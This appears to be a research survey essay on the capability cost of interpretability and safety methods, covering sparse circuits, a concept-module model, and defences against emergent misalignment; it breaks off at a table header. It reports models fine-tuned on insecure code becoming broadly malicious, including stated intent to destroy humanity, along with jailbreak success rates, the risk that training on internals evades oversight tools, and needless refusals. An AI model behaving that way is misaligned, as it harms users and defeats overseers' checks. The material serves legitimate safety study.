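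Part of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, a common processor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on those units and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose ones. Scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks, so software must either multiply by all the zeros or use the slower units.

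A matrix with 1 non-zero weight in 1,000 needs a thousandth of the multiplications, so the slower units, at a sixteenth of the speed, could in theory finish in about a sixtieth of the time. They would break even at about 6% non-zero weights, but Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. The researchers' training method was also not suited to this shortcut, because it needs full-size calculations to decide which weights to keep and the optimiser keeps running averages for the zero weights too. Discarding most of those averages made the models learn worse.

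Better software could therefore remove some of the inefficiency of sparse models, but not all of it. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, so it could never be as efficient as hardware designed for dense models.

The rest of the extra compute is needed because the models learn less well. Many neurons end up "dead" and no longer contribute anything, and the researchers think that training does not search efficiently through the possible patterns of connections. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so they were readable partly because training stopped early. Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase comes from each cause.

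Neither cause quite matches the one in Garrod's argument, a harmful change of inductive bias. Multiplying by zeros wastes compute without changing which function a network learns, and dead neurons and a limit on connections reduce capacity. A harmful change of inductive bias would raise the loss on new text at equal training loss, but Gao and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss and did not look for such a gap.

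One of their results suggests that the bias may not have changed much. The tokens that are hard for sparse models are mostly hard for dense models too, and the two kinds of model match about as closely as dense models trained from different random seeds. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard for any model, and the networks in Cortesi and colleagues' share-price experiment had similar errors but made different predictions. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that sparsity destroys whatever makes transformers generalise.

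Premise 4 is true of weight-sparse training regardless of the mechanism. No leading developer would accept a hundredfold increase in compute for a model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues write that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. One of the two other uses they propose is to train a series of sparse models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, and look for patterns that also appear in frontier models.

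The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on a different signal, had a weaker effect. Premise 2 doesn't apply here, because the dense model keeps its ordinary training and the sparse model is used to inspect it. The compute needed might also be manageable if the sparse model only had to cover a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

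### Whether the circuits are faithful

Accepting the drawbacks of training for readability makes sense only if the circuits show what the model does. A circuit is faithful if the full model uses the same mechanism. Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit could do its task alone and that removing it from the full model badly damaged performance on that task.

They also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. One part of that test sets each supposedly irrelevant node to values it takes on other text, instead of freezing it at its average. If the node is irrelevant, this should make no difference. Early results suggested that this would be much harder for circuits to pass.

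Further experiments in 2026 gave more reason for doubt. In small models trained on simple stories, the same kind of search again tended to find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones. But it also found a circuit for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 for the real task of choosing the right pronoun. Because the model never learned the nonsense task, the search may be assembling circuits from unrelated parts of the model rather than finding mechanisms the model uses.

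Another of these experiments involved choosing "him" or "her" in sentences that mention two people. In the examples used in the search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders. Repeated searches often returned a circuit that gave the wrong answer when both people had the same gender, although the full model usually got those sentences right. The circuits were small and looked sensible, but they misrepresented how the model would behave on new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

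These problems concern the search for circuits, and sparse training could still make models easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without using circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as when the current token is a word straight after a quotation mark.

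They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not, and measuring how much of the damage each restoration undid. A rule passed if the first undid at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would pass automatically.

The researchers tested each rule on ten further pieces of text that had not been used to write or choose it. About 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that passed reliably. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one, compared with 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model.

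There is independent evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to understand. But about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't describe what a weight contributes. A developer would have to use at least a hundred times as much compute, and people would still understand the model only in part.

### A module that expresses outputs as concepts

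Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues challenge the view that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. They leave most of the transformer unchanged and add a "concept module" just before the final step, where the model scores each possible next token.

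An ordinary model computes these scores from a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The concept module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 known concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The module estimates how strongly each concept is present, multiplies that strength by a learned direction, and adds up the results to get k. The second part, u, works the same way, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels and the model has to discover them. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

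The final step is linear, so the score for any token y splits exactly into three terms:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is a list of weights belonging to that token. A user can therefore see how much each concept added to the score, or strengthen or suppress a concept and watch the output change.

Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. The first trains the module to detect the concepts that an automatic annotator has marked in the text. The second trains the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones miss, which keeps the residual small. The third penalises the labelled and unlabelled parts for carrying the same information. During pretraining, the last two adjust only the unlabelled part of the module, so of the three, only the concept-detection loss directly shapes the transformer.

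This additional goal applies throughout training, so its effect doesn't fade as data accumulate, unlike that of the fixed penalty in the one-number example. But recognising that a passage is about publishing probably also helps a model predict its next word. If so, the two goals mostly agree, and the change of bias is fairly harmless.

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models to measure the cost. Two were autoregressive, meaning that they predict one token after another. The other two used causal diffusion, in which the model fills in masked tokens a block at a time. One family of each type had the concept module and the other did not. For each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss the budget could buy. They then fitted a scaling law,

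lowest loss = a · Cᵅ

where C is compute. A more negative exponent α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. A second fit, to all the models together, estimated the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited size and data. The brackets in the table show 90% intervals.

| Model family | Loss exponent α | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
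| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Causal diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The researchers conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale. They then trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with concepts and eight billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens and compared it with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%). The other four models averaged between 60.0% and 67.3%.

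### How well the evidence supports a fixed cost

In both pairs in the table, the exponents differ and their intervals don't overlap, so the module's proportional effect on loss appears to change with compute. If the module always raised the loss by the same proportion, it would change only the coefficient a. Taken literally, the exponents mean that each tenfold increase in compute improves the concept model's loss relative to the ordinary model's by about 2.3% for autoregressive models and about 4.3% for diffusion models, so the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

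Madsen and colleagues don't claim this, because they think the steeper exponents are probably an artefact. The library of concepts has the same number of entries in every model, so in the smallest, the module makes up about 89% of the weights, leaving only nine million for the transformer. Such models do badly for their size, which raises the left-hand end of the curve and makes it look steeper. The module's share falls to about 4% in Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues estimate it would be under 1% in a frontier model.

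This explanation is convincing, but it also removes much of the evidence for a fixed penalty. Without the distortion, the two exponents might be equal, which would mean a fixed proportional penalty, or the concept models' exponent might be slightly less steep, which would mean a growing one. These experiments can't show which is true.

The fits also use a narrow range of compute. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list for the fits run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ for concept models, a factor of about 31. Each exponent comes from four closely spaced budgets, and Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much compute as the largest of them.

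The estimated floors are even less informative. Both models in each pair learned from the same text, so its unpredictability should set about the same floor for both. Yet the estimated floor is about 0.7 lower for the concept models, and the interval for the diffusion model runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The estimates also depend on how loss is measured in diffusion models, since four reasonable methods gave floors between 1.9 and 3.4 for the same ordinary models.

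The scaling law that includes a floor, fitted to the smaller concept models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This suggests that concept models scale smoothly, but it doesn't show how much the concepts raise the loss, because Guide Labs did not train an ordinary 8B model on the same data. That comparison is needed to tell whether the offset at 8B is small, and a scaling law could then convert any difference in loss into compute.

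The comparison with other open models can't take its place, because those models differ from Steerling-8B in data, training methods and compute, and most of them date from 2023 or 2024. Steerling-8B also had problems that probably had little to do with concepts. Its pretraining masked too much of the text in the later stages, and the researchers blame this for a fall of about a quarter in its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its data also contained too little mathematics and code. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired much of this, raising its MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

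These problems would make the module seem to reduce performance more than it does. But Steerling-8B's performance relative to other models looks weaker after it was trained to follow instructions. Before that training, its average score was about 11% below the mean of the six other models. Afterwards, on a different set of six benchmarks, it averaged 33.6%, about 26% below the mean of five other models.

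Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it has built a product around Steerling-8B. Its researchers openly report the distorted small models and the failures in pretraining, and they have released the model. But their measurements don't fully support their main claim, that the penalty is small and fixed. Testing it would take a matched comparison at larger scale, preferably run by another group.

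One of their smaller experiments does have a proper control. After pretraining, the researchers could not steer the model with about a third of the concepts they tested. They therefore ran the same 10-billion-token continuation of training twice, once with special training for steering and once without. The special training improved steering and barely lowered the average score over five benchmarks, which was 51.9% with it and 52.0% without it.

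### Computation that bypasses the interpretable part

The concept module may preserve performance because the model can partly bypass it. The residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to exactly the original hidden state. Unless training deliberately disturbs one of the parts, the final step receives the same information as in an ordinary transformer, so the architecture alone doesn't restrict what the model can learn. Training does encourage the model somewhat to use the concepts, by keeping the residual small and sometimes removing it at random.

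Madsen and colleagues also trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights without the residual, so that its final step received only the concepts. Its loss was much higher throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers kept the residual because of the drop in performance.

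Two of their other experiments also suggest that performance does not depend much on the interpretable part:

- **Compressing the unlabelled concepts.** The researchers made the table of unlabelled concepts about 15 times smaller. Benchmark scores stayed the same, but the share of the output that came through concepts fell from about 90% to 80%, because the model relied more on the residual.
- **Withdrawing the correct labels.** During training, the researchers sometimes replace the model's estimates of which concepts are present with the annotator's labels. When they phased this out completely, ability did not suffer. But a score for how well the concepts' directions matched their names, on a scale from 1 to 5, stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7.

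In both cases, a model became harder to understand without getting worse at its task. This would be expected if the model could encode the information it needed in whatever form worked, including under the wrong label.

In the finished Steerling-8B, before instruction training, concepts account for about 88% of the output by Guide Labs' measure. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one, and because it doesn't account for contributions that cancel. For example, if the labelled concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the measure attributes 90% of the output to concepts, even though the residual supplied half of the final score of 2.

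A bypass does no harm if people can read it. Gao and colleagues' sparse models also have a bypass, a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It lowers the loss and means the sparse part of the network doesn't have to memorise common token pairs. Anyone can look up what the table contributes, whereas the residual in the concept module is a list of unlabelled numbers.

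Even if the residual were zero, a larger gap would remain. The concept module comes after all 32 layers of Steerling-8B, so it can show that a concept influenced the output but not how those layers arrived at it. Weight sparsity constrains every layer, but it takes at least a hundred times as much compute. Because the two methods explain different amounts of the computation, this difference is poor evidence that interpretability now takes little compute. The concept module may well be worth the compute for finding out which topics influenced an answer, but looking for a mesa-optimiser would require understanding the search inside the layers, which the module does not make any clearer.

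## Constraints on fine-tuning meant to prevent misalignment

Some safety interventions try to change what a model learns from a given set of examples, usually during fine-tuning. Much recent work of this kind targets emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in many other contexts.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the security flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were misaligned, ranging from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) recount in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. This is a problem for developers who sell fine-tuning as a service, because a customer's narrow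 dataset can look harmless and still produce a broadly harmful model.

### Why training favours the broad solution

A model can fit the insecure code examples in at least two ways. It can write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it can become malicious in general, with insecure code as one result. The examples don't distinguish between these outcomes, so training is underspecified, and inductive bias determines which one it produces.

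Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared broad and narrow misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). The broadly misaligned solution needs smaller weight changes and is more stable than the narrow one, according to the summary by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning reaches nearby solutions more easily than distant ones, so its ordinary bias favours the broadly misaligned solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had to assume that misaligned solutions are often simpler than aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues measured something similar, although a small change to the weights is not the same as a simple function.

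Constraining fine-tuning to prevent misalignment should be a favourable case for a safety intervention. The developer wants training to reach a different solution that does the narrow task equally well, so performance on that task need not fall. However, the constraint may also stop the model from learning other things it should learn.

Ordinary adjustments to training don't seem to be enough to prevent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice. They varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, then looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite a lower training loss. The largest such difference in alignment shrank as they added evaluation questions, so much of it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the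 bad advice, the more broadly misaligned it became.

### How robust the effect is

Some work questions the evidence for emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. The second round of risky advice had little effect, as if the model had become resistant to it.

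But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again, so the apparent resistance was largely due to the difference in length. Rao and colleagues conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but not that the effect is absent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the training domain. If r is the share of a model's answers that show a given behaviour, its score is

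(r after fine-tuning − r before) / (1 − r before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer is now bad. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped because of its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method left untouched. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence rather than malice.

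Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero. This is good evidence that the bad answers cause the effect, rather than fine-tuning itself. But most of the experiments on defences used one model, one dataset and a handful of questions, so their results may not carry over to others.

### Five kinds of defence

Kaczér and colleagues compared five kinds of defence for use during fine-tuning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 training examples.

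The first defence, a KL penalty, keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If θ is the model's current weights and θ₀ its original ones, training minimises

L(θ) + λ · KL(θ, θ₀)

where L is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 0.1 in their main comparison.

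A feature-distance penalty works in the same way but compares the model's internal activations:

L(θ) + λ‖x(θ) − x(θ₀)‖²

Here x is a long list of activations from every fifth layer.

Preventive steering uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find a vector for "evil", researchers have the model answer the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. The vector e is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. During fine-tuning, they add it to the activations h at one layer,

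h + αe

and they remove it when training ends. Adding an evil direction to prevent evil sounds backwards. But the vector already pushes the model towards the bad answers in the data, so the weights have less reason to change in that direction.

Inoculation prompting does something similar with a written instruction. Throughout training, the developer includes an instruction that describes the model as "an evil, malicious assistant". Because the bad examples fit that instruction, the model can learn to produce them without becoming malicious by default. The developer removes the instruction after training.

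The fifth defence, interleaving, changes the data. The developer mixes ordinary helpful answers into the harmful examples, in this case 5% extra. The simple version picks these answers at random. Kaczér and colleagues also devised a version that picks answers a misaligned model would be unlikely to give. Each candidate's score is

(L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε)

where L_orig is the original model's average loss per token on the answer, L_mis is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops unusually low losses from dominating. If L_orig is 1.0 and L_mis is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The researchers call this a perplexity gap, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method didn't depend on knowing in advance what a customer would upload.

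### What each defence cost

The researchers put each defence through four kinds of test:

- **Broad misalignment** is the share of answers to general questions that a judge model found coherent but harmful.
- **Incoherence** is the share of answers too muddled to count.
- **The narrow task** is giving harmful answers to new questions from the training domain. A high score is good here, because it shows that the model can still learn what is in its data.
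- **Benign learning** covers OpSwap, which is arithmetic with the meanings of the operators exchanged; questions about texts in Faroese; and school mathematics taught by reinforcement learning.

All figures in the table are percentages. The first three columns are averages over the four harmful datasets for the 7-billion-weight model. OpSwap is the hardest version of that task. The mathematics column is for a 3-billion-weight model and averages three runs. The other results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

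| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherence | Narrow task | OpSwap | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | – |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
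| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 | – |

The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect, even when the researchers varied its strength a hundredfold. Inoculation prompting was much more effective on the larger model, where it cut broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% but also lowered the narrow score from 44.4% to 31.7%.

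Some constraints improved ordinary test performance. On the Faroese questions, accuracy averaged over five runs was 40.7% without a defence, 43.2% with inoculation prompting and 48.9% with preventive steering. Kaczér and colleagues are not sure why, but suggest that the steering vector may act as a regulariser that prevents overfitting. Changing the model's inductive bias for safety therefore improved accuracy on new questions, which is unlikely under premise 3.

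### Where a defence blocked learning

The KL penalty kept the model from learning the altered rules in OpSwap. In one version of the task, + and × exchange meanings, so the correct answer to 4 + 2 is 8. The original model assigns almost all the probability to 6, and the penalty discourages any departure from the original model's probabilities, whether an answer is unlikely because it is harmful or because the rules have changed. With the penalty, the model scored 0% or 1% on all three versions with altered operators, no better than before training. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38%.

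The formula alone doesn't fully explain this failure. Suppose the original model gives 8 a one-in-a-million chance, and both terms in the formula are averages over the same tokens. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives 8 a probability of about 70% or 91%, depending on the direction of the divergence. A solution with several such steps would often, but not always, contain a mistake. Perhaps training stalled before the loss reached its minimum, or the penalty had a stronger effect in practice than λ = 0.1 would imply.

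A weaker penalty might do much less damage. For the insecure code, λ = 0.03 reduced broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely changed the narrow score. But the same setting left broad misalignment at 18.4% for the legal advice, so a developer would have to tune the penalty for each dataset. The penalty also did no harm on Faroese. The answers in that task are phrases from the text the model is given, so learning it may not require large changes to the model's confident predictions.

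Preventive steering failed in a different setting, reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the correct answers come from the dataset, and adding a vector to the model's activations doesn't alter them. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own answers while the vector is active. Its accuracy during training averaged 11% or less with steering, compared with 93% without. The training method compares four answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. If all four are wrong, correctness gives it no basis for preferring one over another.

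This explanation fits Kaczér and colleagues' results, though they don't establish the mechanism. After they removed the vector, the model trained with weak steering scored 66.0%, about the same as before training, and the model trained with strong steering scored 38.3%. The inoculation prompt didn't cause a drop like this, presumably because a model can follow an instruction to be evil and still do arithmetic correctly.

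### Why selected data did best

Kaczér and colleagues judge selected interleaving the best method overall. Preventive steering did slightly better on broad misalignment and much better on coherence, but it interfered with the narrow task and with reinforcement learning. The narrow task matters more to some customers than to others. A developer who doesn't want a model to learn to give harmful legal advice, for example, might well prefer steering.

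Selected data probably interferes less with learning because it doesn't restrict how far the weights or predictions can move. It adds examples on which the broadly misaligned solution has a high loss, so it no longer fits the data as well as the narrow solution does. In Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' formula, this increases *a*, the better solution's advantage in loss, without weakening the preference for simplicity.

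Selecting the extra data, rather than choosing it at random, made the most difference to coherence. When the researchers raised the share of extra data from 5% to 50%, incoherence increased from 18.5% to 26.4% with random examples but stayed at 13.4% with selected ones. Many of the highest-scoring candidate examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out with a keyword search.

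Selection made less difference on the larger model. With 5% extra data, broad misalignment was 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones. Getting it below 1% required 20% extra selected data. The extra compute is roughly proportional to the added data, because scoring the candidates takes little. The researchers estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 80 hours for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

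In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which is enough to cause broad misalignment. Adding the model's descriptions of itself to the training data reduced the misalignment more than adding ordinary helpful answers or using inoculation prompting did.

The researchers think that emergent misalignment disrupts a model's character rather than replacing it with a coherent evil one. When they asked misaligned models "Who are you?" a hundred times, most gave many different answers and often named the wrong developer. The comparison of defences covers only one model and one dataset, and the strongest form of the method adds 50% more training examples.

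Inoculation prompting adds no training examples, and Tagade and colleagues note that developers already use it in frontier models. However, instructions similar in meaning to the inoculation prompt can still bring out the bad behaviour, and standard tests can miss this weakness. Adding self-descriptions to the training data made the problem less common.

### Persona vectors and concept ablation

The evidence that preventive steering preserves general ability is fairly good. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), Chen and Arditi recommended the method in a follow-up to the persona vectors paper because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Tang and colleagues tested it on three open models, using vectors for flattery and for hallucination (making things up). MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they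 increased the steering strength.

But other behaviour changed while the MMLU score held steady. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the share of harmful requests that got past one model's refusals fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Hallucination fell much less and stayed at 70% or above in all three models. With the flattery vector, one model became slightly easier to attack, with the success rate rising from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the shifts with the hallucination vector are too large to be chance. Most were improvements, perhaps because steering counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data.

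Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removes directions from a model's activations instead of adding one. They use interpretability tools to find directions for unwanted concepts, then delete them throughout fine-tuning with the same projection that Sun and colleagues apply to weight updates. The model has to learn the task without those concepts, and the developer stops deleting them after training. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold on a Mistral model.

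Drake and Eberstadt warn that acting against a misaligned persona can backfire. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the misaligned direction during training, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues recommend. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, whereas steering in random directions lowered it to between 15.5% and 19.4%. They infer that removing the direction is not safe for every dataset.

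Their result is less worrying for concept ablation, because ablation uses a projection to delete the persona's whole direction instead of subtracting a fixed vector. Subtracting a fixed vector pushes training to restore the persona by strengthening it in the weights. With a projection, strengthening the persona along the deleted direction has no effect on the output, so training isn't pushed to do it. The model might still express the persona through other directions, and Drake and Eberstadt found that different harmful datasets produce personas that overlap only partly.

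### When a constraint makes a model less safe

Most of these experiments fine-tune models with a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction, so that the model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 32 has only 256,000. Developers use adapters to save memory and computation. They also impose a hard bias, because they rule out any correction of rank greater than r.

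Restricting fine-tuning to a small, low-rank adapter may encourage emergent misalignment. The research organisation FAR.AI (2025) proposed in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn a specialised skill for writing insecure code, so training instead amplifies a malicious persona that the model already contains. An adapter with very low rank would learn too little to amplify the persona, so misalignment should be highest at intermediate ranks.

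FAR.AI fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Loss on new insecure code fell steadily as the rank increased, while misalignment rose until a rank of around 50 and then fell. The evidence is weak, as FAR.AI acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two questions accounted for most of them, and some misalignment remained at high ranks, where the constraint should hardly matter.

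Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer pattern on the general-purpose model of the same size. Misalignment after training on insecure code fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Training all the weights produced almost none. On smaller models, misalignment was low at every rank. The two experiments therefore had opposite results at the lowest ranks, which produced the least misalignment of any adapter in one and the most in the other. The only result they shared was that misalignment fell between medium and high ranks on this dataset.

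Relaxing the constraint beyond medium ranks improved safety, and the high-rank adapters also learned the coding task better. The pattern doesn't hold for all harmful data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, 22% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that bad medical advice is closer to general misalignment than insecure code is, so even an unconstrained model becomes generally misaligned.

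They also penalised the distance between the new and original weights, using the term λ‖θ − θ₀‖², while training all the weights on insecure code. Misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, although this penalty might have been expected to favour the broad solution, which Soligo and colleagues found needs smaller weight changes. However, the strongest penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code at all. Like the KL penalty on OpSwap, it suppressed change in general, not harmful change specifically.

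### The debate over using a model's internals in training

Preventive steering and concept ablation both alter a model's internal activations during training. Researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Nanda defends research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing in part that they may be easier to make work than critics expect.

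The reasoning is that gradient descent finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If an acceptable solution is harder to learn than the default bad one by an amount b, and a way round the intervention is harder by an amount e, training should find the acceptable solution as long as b is less than e. The intervention can therefore work even if it is possible to get round. Nanda thinks such methods will work best for shaping how a model generalises, as when a developer wants narrow misalignment instead of broad, and cites concept ablation as a case where this seems to work.

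By the same reasoning, an intervention should barely reduce performance if a nearby solution does the task equally well and satisfies the constraint. If no such solution exists, training must either overcome the intervention or fail at the task, as it did on OpSwap with the KL penalty.

The main objection is that a tool used in training is no longer an independent check, because training may have left a problem in place that the tool can no longer detect. One commenter on Nanda's post adds that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still look for problems in the model's internals, but may have nothing else to check after training on the internals.

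Nanda replies that interpretability covers many different tools, and that training against one may leave others reliable. It is also not settled whether any of these tools is good enough to audit a model. Nanda also points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals. Experiments are needed to measure how much each training method damages each tool.

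*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the objection for today's language models but not for every possible system. Byrnes argues that human compassion works partly in this way, because people feel bad when they merely believe a friend is suffering, so a belief inside the brain affects its reward. In Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and the reward changes the desires without directly rewriting the beliefs that triggered it. Language models lack this separation. Byrnes also concedes that even a system with it could come to repeat bad plans that happened to escape detection.

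The objection is weaker for preventive steering and concept ablation than for training that rewards a model for passing a test, because neither method gives the model a score to improve. It doesn't apply to selected interleaving, which uses only the losses of misaligned models on ordinary text. A developer who relies on that method can reserve every interpretability tool for checking the finished model.

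## Safety training data and the loss of general ability

Developers use defences against emergent misalignment to steer how a model generalises. Most safety training has the simpler aim of teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and it has caused the best-documented losses of ability in language models. Those losses support Garrod's argument only if a changed inductive bias caused them. Forgetting, needless refusals or a real conflict of objectives could produce losses that look the same.

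### Refusal training in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Other researchers had created it by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-32B on worked solutions, which made it much better at reasoning but much less safe. It gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 harmful questions, compared with 16.7% for Qwen-32B.

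Huang and colleagues then safety-trained s1.1-32B for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets, SafeChain or DirectRefusal. Each SafeChain example contains a long chain of thought about a harmful request, followed by a refusal. In DirectRefusal, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

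| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
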